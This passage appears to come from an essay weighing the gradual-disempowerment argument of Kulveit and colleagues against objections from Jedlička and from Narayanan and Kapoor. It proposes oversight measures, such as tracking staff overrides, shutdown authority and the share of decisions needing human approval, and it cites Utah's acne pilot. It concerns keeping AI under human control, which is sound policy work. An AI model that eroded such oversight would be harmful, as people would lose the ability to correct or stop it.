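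Jedlička objects that the paper describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. All the feedback loops it describes make matters worse, but real societies also have strikes, boycotts, elections and new laws. Opposition seems likely, since most American adults already say that AI is developing too fast. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. Their argument is more convincing for a firm in a competitive market than for a large country, which can apply the same law to all its firms.

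Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone could supervise such a large volume of fast, complex work. So far there is little sign of the process they fear. AI assists with about 5% of American working hours, and most executives report no effect on employment.

Planners can still watch for it. An institution would have to record how often its staff overrule the AI, how well they work when it is unavailable, and who has the authority to turn it off, because adoption rates and hours of use don't measure influence. In Utah's acne pilot, a doctor approves every prescription beforehand in the first stage and none in later stages, and the share that a doctor reviews afterwards eventually falls to about a tenth. These steps are reasonable for acne cream, but if hospitals, banks and benefit offices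 all took similar ones, each might have equally good reasons and no agency would have considered the combined effect. A government could keep a register of such schemes, with the share of decisions in each that still need a person's approval, and have its legislature debate their combined effect every year.
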